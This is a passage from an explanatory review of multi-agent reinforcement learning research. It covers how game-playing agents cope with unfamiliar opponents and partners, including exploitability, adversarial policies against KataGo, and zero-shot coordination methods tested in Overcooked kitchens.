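| Player 1 from run A | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Player 1 from run B | 19 | 32 | 20 |
| Player 1 from run C | 22 | 20 | 28 |

The diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and its average, D̄, is 30. The other six entries come from agents that never met in training, and their average, Ō, is 20. The proportional loss is

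R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄ = (30 − 20) / 30 = 0.33,

so these agents lose a third of their reward when they play with a stranger.

Lanctot and colleagues first applied the measure to independent learners, which treat the other agent as part of the environment. In the laser tag game, two agents move around a small grid world and see only part of it. An agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with its beam, which sends the other back to a starting position. In the gathering game, the agents collect apples and cannot tag each other. In the pathfinding game, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations.

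The researchers also tested agents trained with Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), a faster, parallel version of PSRO. PSRO trains new policies against mixtures of earlier ones. DCH trains a fixed number of levels at once, and agents at each level learn to play against a mixture of policies from their own level and the levels below. The table shows the proportional loss for independent learners and for DCH agents with ten levels.

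| Game | Independent learners | DCH |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 2.2% | None |

The unfamiliar co-players in these tests were trained with the same method as the agents they met, which is the mildest of the four kinds of unfamiliarity, yet independent learners still lost up to 72% of their reward. The loss grew with map size, as each agent saw less of what was happening. In gathering and pathfinding, agents hardly need to respond to each other, so it made little difference which agent they met.

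Training against a mixture removed most of the loss in laser tag without making the agents much worse with familiar co-players. On the small map, DCH agents that had trained together scored 28.2 in total, compared with 30.4 for independent learners. On the medium map, the DCH agents scored higher, at 27.0 compared with 23.1. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

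Laser tag is competitive, but these scores add the two agents' points together. A lower score means that the agents made fewer tags between them, and it doesn't show which agent won.

In a purely competitive game, proportional loss cannot show how weak agents are against unfamiliar opponents. Suppose agents from several runs play one another in a game where every match has a winner and a loser, and either agent can take either side. Each win for one run is a loss for another, so the average win rate against strangers is always 50%. The average against familiar opponents is also 50%, so the proportional loss would be zero even if all the agents had serious weaknesses. The measure could still be useful in Capture the Flag for assessing how well teammates from different populations work together, but detecting weaknesses against opponents requires a different measure.

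### Why beating a population does not limit exploitability

An agent's exploitability depends on how it performs against the best possible reply to its strategy. The training population may not contain that reply, so an agent can beat every member of the population and still lose badly to an opponent outside it.

Ranking agents by their results against a population can place an exploitable agent above one that no opponent can exploit. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population has 20 agents that always play scissors and 10 that always play rock. Against this population, an agent that always plays rock wins two thirds of its matches and draws the rest, but it would lose every match to an opponent that always plays paper. An agent that chooses among the three moves at random wins only a third of its matches and loses a third, but no opponent can do better than break even against it on average.

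Lanctot and colleagues measure exploitability by adding up what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy:

NashConv(σ) = Σ_i [ max over σ′_i of u_i(σ′_i, σ_{−i}) − u_i(σ) ].

Here σ is the set of players' strategies, u_i is player *i*'s average payoff, and σ_{−i} is the other players' strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and both players always play rock, each could gain 1 by changing to paper, so the total is 2. The total is 0 if both choose uniformly at random.

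In real training too, the least exploitable method may not have the best average results. Lanctot and colleagues compared methods on Leduc poker, whose six-card deck makes the game small enough for a computer to find the best reply exactly. Neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past strategies, ended with lower exploitability than PSRO or DCH. But PSRO and DCH won more against a fixed set of other players. The researchers suggest that these two methods are better at recognising and adapting to an opponent's mistakes, though they play somewhat less safely.

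In Capture the Flag, no one can calculate the best response to an agent exactly. Researchers can only train or recruit an opponent and see how well it does against the agent, which gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

### Cycles and the spinning top

Some games may need much larger populations than others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's overall strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles, as rock, paper and scissors do. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because players of moderate skill can have many styles, each good against some and bad against others. The shape narrows again towards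 the upper end, where skill matters more than style.

A simplified version of the model divides all strategies into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles occur only within a layer. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, dynamite, that beat the other three, dynamite would have a layer to itself, and rock, paper and scissors would share the one below.

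In self-play, an agent that always looks for a strategy that beats its current opponent can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without finding dynamite. If it has to beat rock, paper and scissors together, only dynamite works. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of training keeps improving if each new strategy beats every current member of the population and the population is at least as large as the lowest layer that any member occupies.

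PBT does not meet this last condition because it selects agents by overall rating, and an agent can have a high rating while consistently losing to a particular opponent. The theorem gives a reason to train against many opponents, but it does not guarantee that the FTW population kept improving.

The layers may also be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that games contain huge cycles by treating moves as signals. Early in a game, while either player can still win or lose, each can use its moves to send the other a number. A large set of strategies can then each send their own number, read the opponent's, and follow a shared list of which strategy in each pair loses on purpose. The list can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through the whole set. If each player can send *n* bits, the set can contain about 2ⁿ strategies. For noughts and crosses, *n* is 5.58,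 which gives 47 strategies. For Go, it is at least 1,000, and for ten minutes of a modern game such as *Quake*, at least 36,000.

No population could contain nearly that many strategies. But nobody trying to win would play these strategies, since one of each pair loses deliberately. The proof therefore shows that cycles exist without showing that good players get caught in them, so Czarnecki and colleagues also examined nine real games and found the spinning-top shape in each.

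*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tests the idea with records of real chess games. Cycles were common among players rated between 1300 and 1700, and the paper suggests this is one reason people get stuck at that level. The paper also tests whether training needs a larger population where cycles are larger. The smallest population that worked did not always match the size of the largest group of cyclic strategies, so that size is only a rough guide to how many agents to train.

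### A league, public matches and held-out games

One way to find an agent's weaknesses during training is to include opponents that try to exploit them. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, AlphaStar builds on ideas from the Capture the Flag work, including training in a population. Its agents trained in a league against a range of earlier agents. The league also included exploiters, which try to beat particular agents and need not be strong against anyone else. Czarnecki and colleagues mention these exploiters as an example of a wider problem, in which an agent learns to beat its training opponents with a strategy that other opponents could easily defeat.

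The FTW population had no exploiters. An agent that had found one rival's weakness but lost to most others would probably have copied a stronger agent and lost what it had learned. In a league with exploiters, such an agent is useful because the others have to learn to defend against it.

OpenAI Five, which plays the team strategy game *Dota 2*, is a useful comparison because it reached a very high level without a population. It learned by self-play, with 80% of matches against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Copies of one network controlled all five players on a team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI's staff designed the system's reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. In April 2019, the system beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

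OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. The human players abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, often because they were losing or disliked the selection of characters. Without these games, its win rate was 99.0%.

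These human opponents varied widely in skill and style, which made them a broader test than FTW's 40 players. But teams played only 2.3 games on average, so few had anything like the six hours that FTW's testers had to find a weakness. The games also used only 17 of *Dota 2*'s 117 characters and left out some items, so the result does not cover the full game. Still, if self-play alone can achieve this record, a high win rate against people is weak evidence that an agent needed a population.

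DeepMind's XLand project tested agents on unfamiliar tasks. XLand is a three-dimensional environment in which a program generates both the worlds and the rules of the multiplayer games played in them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind trained several generations of agents there, each of which began by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held out from training, and the paper describes those tasks as impossible for people too. With some further training, the agents could also adapt to complex tasks unlike those they had trained on.

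FTW agents played only Capture the Flag, so XLand is a much stronger test of adapting to new games. It is weaker evidence about new opponents, because an agent can do well across many unfamiliar games and still be vulnerable to an opponent that has studied how it plays one of them.

### Opponents trained against a frozen agent

The hardest test is an opponent that trains against one frozen agent, called the victim. The strategy it learns, called an adversarial policy, may be useless against any other agent.

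*Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrates such attacks in simulated contests between robots, including a football penalty shootout and a fight between two humanoids in a round arena. The victims trained in pairs, without population-based training, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, and each played against randomly chosen older versions of the other. Each victim therefore faced some variety, but all its opponents came from a single line of training.

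A better-known example of a vulnerable agent is KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that adversarial policies won more than 97% of their games against it. Human amateurs can easily beat these policies, which defeat KataGo by causing it to make serious blunders.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. In the layered model of games, all three would have to belong to the same layer, because a strategy in a higher layer beats everything below it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles mostly disappear near the top, at least for learned policies. Czarnecki and colleagues had already suggested that cycles may affect learning programs more than people. An amateur playing to win would seldom find the adversary's strategy, but a program trained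 only against KataGo earns reward for anything that makes KataGo lose.

Neither these robots nor KataGo came from a population trained as FTW was, so the attacks do not show how well such a population would resist them. They do show that a very strong agent with experience of many earlier opponents can still be vulnerable. The FTW testers' success on the fixed map suggests the same is true of a population-trained agent, though it took two people six hours on one map. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report training an artificial opponent against frozen FTW agents. Such an opponent could play far more matches than the testers did.

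Such attacks can take a lot of computation, because training an opponent takes many games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation because it trains no opponent. It searches for a varied collection of game situations in which the agent plays badly. To exploit these mistakes, a real opponent would still have to steer the match into one of those situations.

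The obvious defence is to retrain the victim with the adversary among its opponents. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) first builds a stronger attack by training a second network to imitate the victim and letting the adversary use that network's predictions of the victim's actions. Retraining victims against these adversaries made them substantially more resilient, including to adversaries from other algorithms. But a retrained victim is still a fixed policy, so a new opponent can train against it. Exploiters in a league repeat this process throughout training, so the agents face new attacks as they change. Once training ends, the league's agents also stop adapting, and their opponents can keep learning.

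## How well do they work with unfamiliar partners?

Two agents can each play a cooperative game very well and still fail together, because each has learned habits that suit a different partner. Training with varied partners or in varied environments prevents much of this failure, and in recent trials it also produced agents that worked better with people. But most of the evidence comes from one small cooking game.

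### Why strangers make cooperation harder

In many cooperative games, no strategy guarantees a good result with every partner. By contrast, an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random breaks even on average against any opponent. A partner's mistakes also hurt both players, whereas an opponent's mistakes help the agent in many competitive games.

Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers, without seeing the other's choice, and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. In self-play, some training runs end with both copies pulling the left lever and others with both pulling the right. Every run has a self-play score of 1. If researchers pair players from separate runs, half of the pairs match. The average score, called the cross-play score, is therefore 0.5, the same as if both players chose at random.

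Pulling the left lever is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only because both players make it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the cross-play score for two separate runs, A and B, as

XP = 𝔼[ (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / 2 ],

where J is a pair's average score and A₁ is the first player from run A. Joint policy correlation compares the same kinds of pairing. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of doing well in such pairings with no further training.

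If a third lever gives a reward of 0.9 when both players pull it, agents trained by self-play ignore it, because matching on either of the other two gives 1. But the third lever is the best choice with a stranger, since it is the only one a sensible stranger can tell apart from the others. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues built a training method called Other-Play on this idea in 2020. During training, it randomly swaps the labels of interchangeable parts of the game for one of the players. A partner that always pulls "left" then pulls each of the identical levers half the time, so trying to match it earns only 0.5 on average, and the agents learn to use the third lever.

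Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on the card game Hanabi, where the colours of the cards are interchangeable. Their agents did better than ordinary self-play agents when paired with partners from other training runs, and also in preliminary tests with people. But the method requires researchers to know which parts of a game are interchangeable, and many conventions don't come from an exact symmetry.

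### What conventions cost in a kitchen

Micah Carroll and colleagues turned the video game *Overcooked* into a test of cooperation in 2019. Two chefs share a small grid kitchen. In the usual version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. Carroll's team found that self-play agents did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, and that training with a model of human play helped.

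In a recent repetition of the experiment, the loss with unfamiliar partners varied by kitchen. For *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten self-play agents from different random starts in each of five standard kitchens.

| Kitchen | Score with a copy of itself | Score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 |
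| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |

In Coordination Ring, a pair's output drops from about 14 soups to two when the partners are unfamiliar. The kitchen is a loop, and the chefs get in each other's way unless they go round it in the same direction. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that when separately trained agents stood in one corner holding an onion, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

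Kang and colleagues also used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to occupy four different goals. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with partners from their own training run but only 77 with agents from other runs. Keeping just one goal occupied earns about 99 points, so mismatched goals can't fully explain the low score. Agents that head for the same square bounce back to where they were, so they may have blocked one another for much of the game.

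### Training with a population of partners

The usual remedy has two stages. Researchers first train a set of K partners and freeze them. They then train a new agent, the cooperator, to do as well as possible with all of them on average:

maximise over π: (1/K) · Σ_k J(π, π_k).

The result is a best response to the population. FTW agents, by contrast, learned at the same time as their teammates. Most research on the two-stage method is about how to make the partners different enough.

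Fictitious Co-Play, from 2021, trains partners by self-play from different random starts and keeps copies of each from early and midway through training, so the cooperator trains with both beginners and experts. In Kang and colleagues' tests with 30 such partners, the cross-play score rose from 32 to 107 in Counter Circuit and from 41 to 166 in Coordination Ring. But cooperators scored less with copies of themselves than plain self-play agents did, with 103 instead of 158 in Counter Circuit and 159 instead of 287 in Coordination Ring.

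Self-play agents trained from different random starts can still learn the same convention. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five populations of four self-play agents on a game where two players have to meet at one of four landmarks. On average, the agents in a population favoured only 2.8 different landmarks, and in one population all four favoured the same one. Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but four agents choosing landmarks independently at random would favour about as many, 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) or 2.7 on average. Nothing in self-play makes separate runs learn different conventions, so a small population is likely to miss some.

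Maximum Entropy Population training adds such a push. It gives the partners a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the population's average policy:

reward + η · H(π̄), where π̄ = (1/K) · Σ_k π_k.

The bonus is a crude measure of variety. Suppose two partners reach a junction. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy is half left and half right, with an entropy of 0.69. If both toss a coin, the average policy and the bonus are the same, although neither partner has a convention for the cooperator to learn. The game's reward discourages such random play only where it lowers the score.

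Another method, CoMeDi, rewards each new partner for doing badly with the existing ones. A partner could collect this reward by sabotaging any game with a stranger. To prevent this, CoMeDi has the new partner start some games with an existing one, replaces the existing one with a copy of the new partner partway through, and rewards the two copies for doing well from there.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play is not enough to show that a method works. In Forced Coordination, the maximum-entropy agents scored 38 with themselves and 43 with others, but they delivered only about two soups in either case.

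### Partners with hidden rewards

Partners can also differ in what they are rewarded for. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, from 2023, treats a person's preferences as a reward that the other player cannot see. Later studies give each training partner a random mixture of extra rewards for events such as washing dishes or boiling rice. The FTW agent's thirteen weights set the same kind of reward, but selection kept the weights that helped agents win Capture the Flag matches, while researchers in these studies vary the weights to produce different habits.

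*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compares three populations of 24 partners each. The researchers used a harder version of *Overcooked* with two recipes and time limits, and trained a best response to each population. They tested the cooperators with 12 new partners that had hidden rewards.

| Training partners | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
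|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| Maximum entropy | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| Hidden rewards | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

Training with hidden-reward partners gave the best score in every kitchen, by a wide margin in Ring. But the test partners were generated in the same way, which favours a cooperator trained on such partners.

Kang and colleagues' method, state blocking, provides stronger evidence that varied rewards help. It picks a situation that has come up in the game and penalises partners for getting close to it:

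partner's reward = shared reward − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε).

For example, a partner that must avoid the square in front of one pot learns another way to make soup. A single network plays all of these partners, with the blocked state as an extra input. The cooperator does not receive this input and learns only from the shared reward. It practices half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

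Some states are essential, such as the one where a chef picks up a plate, and blocking them would produce useless partners. The method therefore estimates how much each block would reduce value, ΔV, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to e^(−β·ΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so every state is equally likely to be blocked at first. By the end, a block that reduces value by 2 points is about a seventh as likely as one that doesn't reduce it.

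The researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered in Counter Circuit.

| Version | Cross-play score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 168 |
| Without predictions of the partner's next action | 142 |
| Penalty only for reaching the exact state | 123 |
| Blocked states chosen at random | 119 |
| Without practice with copies of itself | 69 |
| Without blocked partners | 38 |

The last row keeps everything except the partners with altered rewards, and it is hardly better than plain self-play. So in this kitchen, nearly all the benefit depends on varying the partners' rewards. In the game with four goals, state blocking scored 957 in cross-play, while the next best method scored 236. One reason for caution is that Kang and colleagues chose the penalty size and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, while their table of settings lists a single setting for each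 rival method across all kitchens.

These methods use rewards to train better practice partners, then discard the rewards. Only the cooperator's policy transfers to a new partner. The results therefore don't show that a reward would work for a new learner, a question Zheng and colleagues tested in their grid worlds. They suggest that the variety of internal rewards in the FTW population could have made its agents more robust. But copying would have reduced that variety over time, and DeepMind did not report how FTW agents from separate populations play together.

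A hidden reward is also an imprecise way to specify a partner. Teiletche and colleagues had a language model describe different styles of play, then turn each description into either a program that chose the partner's moves or a reward function used to train a network. The same model watched recordings and judged whether each partner played as described. The programs did so in 66% of cases and the reward-trained networks in 43%. In a food-gathering game, the figures were 61% and 13%. Cooperators that practised with the programs also did better with new partners in all four games tested. Varied rewards may still produce useful variety, but researchers can't assume that each partner will do what its reward was meant to encourage.

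### Varying the kitchen instead

In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues reported that a single self-play agent can learn to work with unfamiliar partners if its surroundings vary enough. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains an agent with copies of itself in many computer-generated kitchens. An agent that always sees the same kitchen can rely on a fixed route, but that route may not work in a new kitchen, so an agent trained in many kitchens has to learn more general ways of sharing work and keeping out of its partner's way. They found that these agents cooperated well with people without having trained with a varied population of partners.

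Later tests give mixed support. The table shows cross-play scores from Kang and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Maximum entropy | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| Varied kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

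Training in varied kitchens beat plain self-play in every kitchen. It came close to Fictitious Co-Play or passed it in two kitchens, but fell well behind in the other two. It used 3 billion training steps, a hundred times as many as most of the other methods. The comparison may be unfair to Jha's method, though, because Kang and colleagues list only five environments for it, based on the standard kitchens. If the agent saw little beyond those five, it missed most of the variety that the method depends on.

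Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of variety separately in a simpler game, where two agents have to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with a population of partners. Agents trained by self-play with moving goals coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both the locations and the partner were new, these self-play agents scored about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variety.

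Their method for training with both, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains partners by self-play in many generated kitchens. The cooperator then practises there with six of these partners, each at three stages of training. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. Zhang and colleagues added a side task in which the cooperator's network predicts the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Removing this task clearly lowered performance with partners from other runs.

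The finished agents had never seen the five standard kitchens, but on average they did better there in cross-play than rival agents that had trained in each one. In 100 other new kitchens, the rival agents trained in a single kitchen failed, and the new method also beat self-play training on varied kitchens.

FTW agents also had both kinds of variety, with new maps and changing teammates in each match, so their success in mixed teams with people can't show which kind mattered more, or whether either did.

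### Recognising what kind of partner it is

A cooperator trained with many partners may settle on one safe way of playing that suits all of them moderately well. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and every Alice has her own code. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and earns nothing if he passes. He learns the number after each round.

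If Bob doesn't know the code, a guess is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point on average, so a Bob who never learns should always pass, which earns 0. A Bob who remembers can pass the first time he sees a signal and guess from then on. Once he has seen three signals, he can work out the fourth, so he almost always earns 13 of the 16 possible points. But passing is much easier to learn. When Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with larger and larger groups of Alices, he drifted towards one general policy instead of adapting to each Alice.

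Their solution trains several specialists. It groups the practice partners by how well they play with one another, using the similarity

s(A, B) = (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / (J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)).

If two pairs score 100 on their own and 50 when mixed, their similarity is 0.5. The method trains one best response for each group. It also trains networks to predict a partner's next subgoal, such as picking up an onion. During a game, it compares each group's predictor with one trained on all the partners, and uses the best response for the group whose predictor matches most closely.

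Ni and colleagues' approach matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens where the chefs could see everything, and in all seven where they could see only part of the kitchen. It also gained more from a larger pool of practice partners when they varied the pool from 5 to 75. They call the approach theory of mind, but predicting simple movements worked nearly as well as predicting subgoals. The benefit may therefore come mainly from sorting partners into types, and only a little from understanding their intentions.

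The 2025 study of latent strategies describes a related method called TALENTS. A network compresses recordings of play into short lists of numbers that it can use to predict a player's next actions. A program sorts these lists into clusters, and the cooperator learns to adjust its play to each cluster. During a game, each cluster predicts the partner's next action. Its weight then rises or falls depending on the probability it gave to the action the partner took.

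Partners may change roles mid-game, so the method keeps every cluster's weight from falling too low. Suppose there are two clusters, "cook" and "server", and each of the partner's actions fits one of them four times as well as the other. After 100 actions that fit "cook", ordinary updating would need more than 100 that fit "server" before "server" had the greater weight. Spreading 10% of the total weight evenly over the clusters at every step would reduce that to two. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, the version without this sharing scored lower in the second half.

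With hidden-reward partners in both training and testing, TALENTS scored 842 in the Open kitchen, compared with 470 for a plain best response. In Ring, the scores were nearly equal, at 648 and 640. In Forced Coordination, the plain best response scored higher, with 79 to TALENTS's 57. The researchers suggest that TALENTS practised with too many poor partners there to learn the task well.

### Partners that do only part of the job

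Teiletche and colleagues tested with partners unlike the usual self-play agents. For each of four games, they wrote four simple programs by hand and did not show them to the language model that produced the training partners. In *Overcooked*, for example, one program only fills pots and another only fetches plates and serves soup, so the cooperator has to do whatever its partner leaves undone.

PopGen had the highest average in all four games and the best score with 14 of the 16 test partners. The *Overcooked* result is less convincing when broken down by partner.

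| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills pots only | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Fetches plates and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Fills pots and starts cooking | 341 | 81 | 150 |
| Waits for soup and serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 41 |

PopGen's lead comes entirely from one partner. Over the other three, CoMeDi averages 88 and PopGen 47.

The low scores for Fictitious Co-Play may be weak evidence about the method in general. In this kitchen, its self-play partners put onions in pots but almost never delivered soup. Teiletche and colleagues see this as another collapse into a narrow range of behaviour, but the partners may have had too little training. Kang and colleagues' self-play agents delivered at least seven soups in a game, though in other kitchens.

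Variety mattered for PopGen. Cooperators trained with only one or two different programs all failed almost completely with at least one test partner. The worst scores improved substantially when cooperators trained with three or more programs.

### How far the benchmarks mislead

Each of the five studies reports that its own method did best overall, and none compares its method with any of the other four. They also define "unfamiliar partner" differently.

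| Study | Artificial test partners | People |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 12 agents with hidden rewards | 119, in three kitchens |
| Ni and colleagues | Agents with random extra rewards, like the training partners | None |
| Kang and colleagues | Agents from other runs and from other methods | 40, in five kitchens |
| Teiletche and colleagues | 16 handwritten programs in four games | None |
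| Zhang and colleagues | Agents from other runs of the same method | 73, in two kitchens |

An agent from another run of the same method can share the cooperator's weaknesses, and a method could score well simply because every run learns the same convention. To guard against this, Kang and colleagues also paired their agents with partners from five other methods, and state blocking again had the highest average score.

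Many studies also use a simulated person, a network trained to copy recorded human moves. It can reproduce common habits, but it does not learn during the game or change its approach when something goes wrong, as a person might, so good results with it do not replace a trial with real people.

The three human trials are the best evidence that these methods help agents work with unfamiliar people. In Kang and colleagues' trial, each person played one-minute games with seven kinds of agent without knowing which was which. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per soup delivered, and received the best ratings for teamwork. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the agents trained with varied partners and kitchens scored highest, and people found them more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. In the third trial, which used four-minute games, TALENTS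 earned significantly higher team scores than both of its rivals.

A team's score does not show whether the agent or the person adapted. For example, a person can notice that an agent always goes clockwise and move the same way. An agent with a simple, predictable habit might therefore do well with people without responding to them.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the rival methods. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the TALENTS work with the same 119 people. In that version, a plain best response averaged 90 points with artificial partners in the Ring kitchen, while TALENTS averaged 547. In the later version, which used different training populations, the plain best response averaged about 422 and TALENTS about 604, so most of TALENTS's apparent advantage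 in that kitchen disappeared.

*Overcooked* is a narrow test. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with strangers, and nearly all of them use the same kitchens for training and testing. The game has only two players, who share one reward, and in the standard version both can see everything. Capture the Flag has hidden information and both teammates and opponents.

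None of the five studies uses Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, which puts trained agents into games with groups of players they did not train with. Its games include versions of *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, where players' interests partly conflict, so it is a better test for rewards like those from Wang and colleagues' shared networks, which might lead an agent to clean up for strangers who do nothing in return.

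### What the agents represent about their partners

Only Zhang and colleagues examined what a cooperator's network had learned about its partner. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the network's activity whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier did better than chance and improved as the game went on. They found no such information when they ran the same test on an agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens.

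This is some of the clearest evidence that training with varied partners can lead an agent to represent them. But the two agents also differ in the side task of predicting the next state, so either difference could explain the result. The self-play agent never trained with a partner less skilled than itself, so tracking a partner's skill would have been of little use to it.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the classifier to games with people. The people it labelled as late-stage partners reported the most *Overcooked* experience on average, though the relationship was loose. The agent's behaviour also varied with its partner's skill. In one situation, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, apparently leaving the other pot to its partner. With a poorly trained partner, it more often carried the onion to the other pot to complete a soup. The researchers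 did not test whether changing the network's activity would make the agent treat an expert as a beginner, so it remains unclear whether the agent uses the information the classifier found.

The other studies describe behaviour or add a separate component for classifying partners. Teiletche and colleagues, for example, counted which jobs their cooperator did. It served about eight soups per game and almost never loaded an onion when its partner filled and started the pots, but it loaded about five onions and served nothing when its partner only fetched plates and served. An agent with no representation of its partner could appear to adapt in the same way by fetching an onion whenever a pot is empty and a plate whenever soup is ready.

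None of the five studies tests which goal its cooperator pursues. In *Overcooked*, filling pots, fetching plates and helping a partner all lead to delivered soup, so an agent pursuing any of these goals could score highly.
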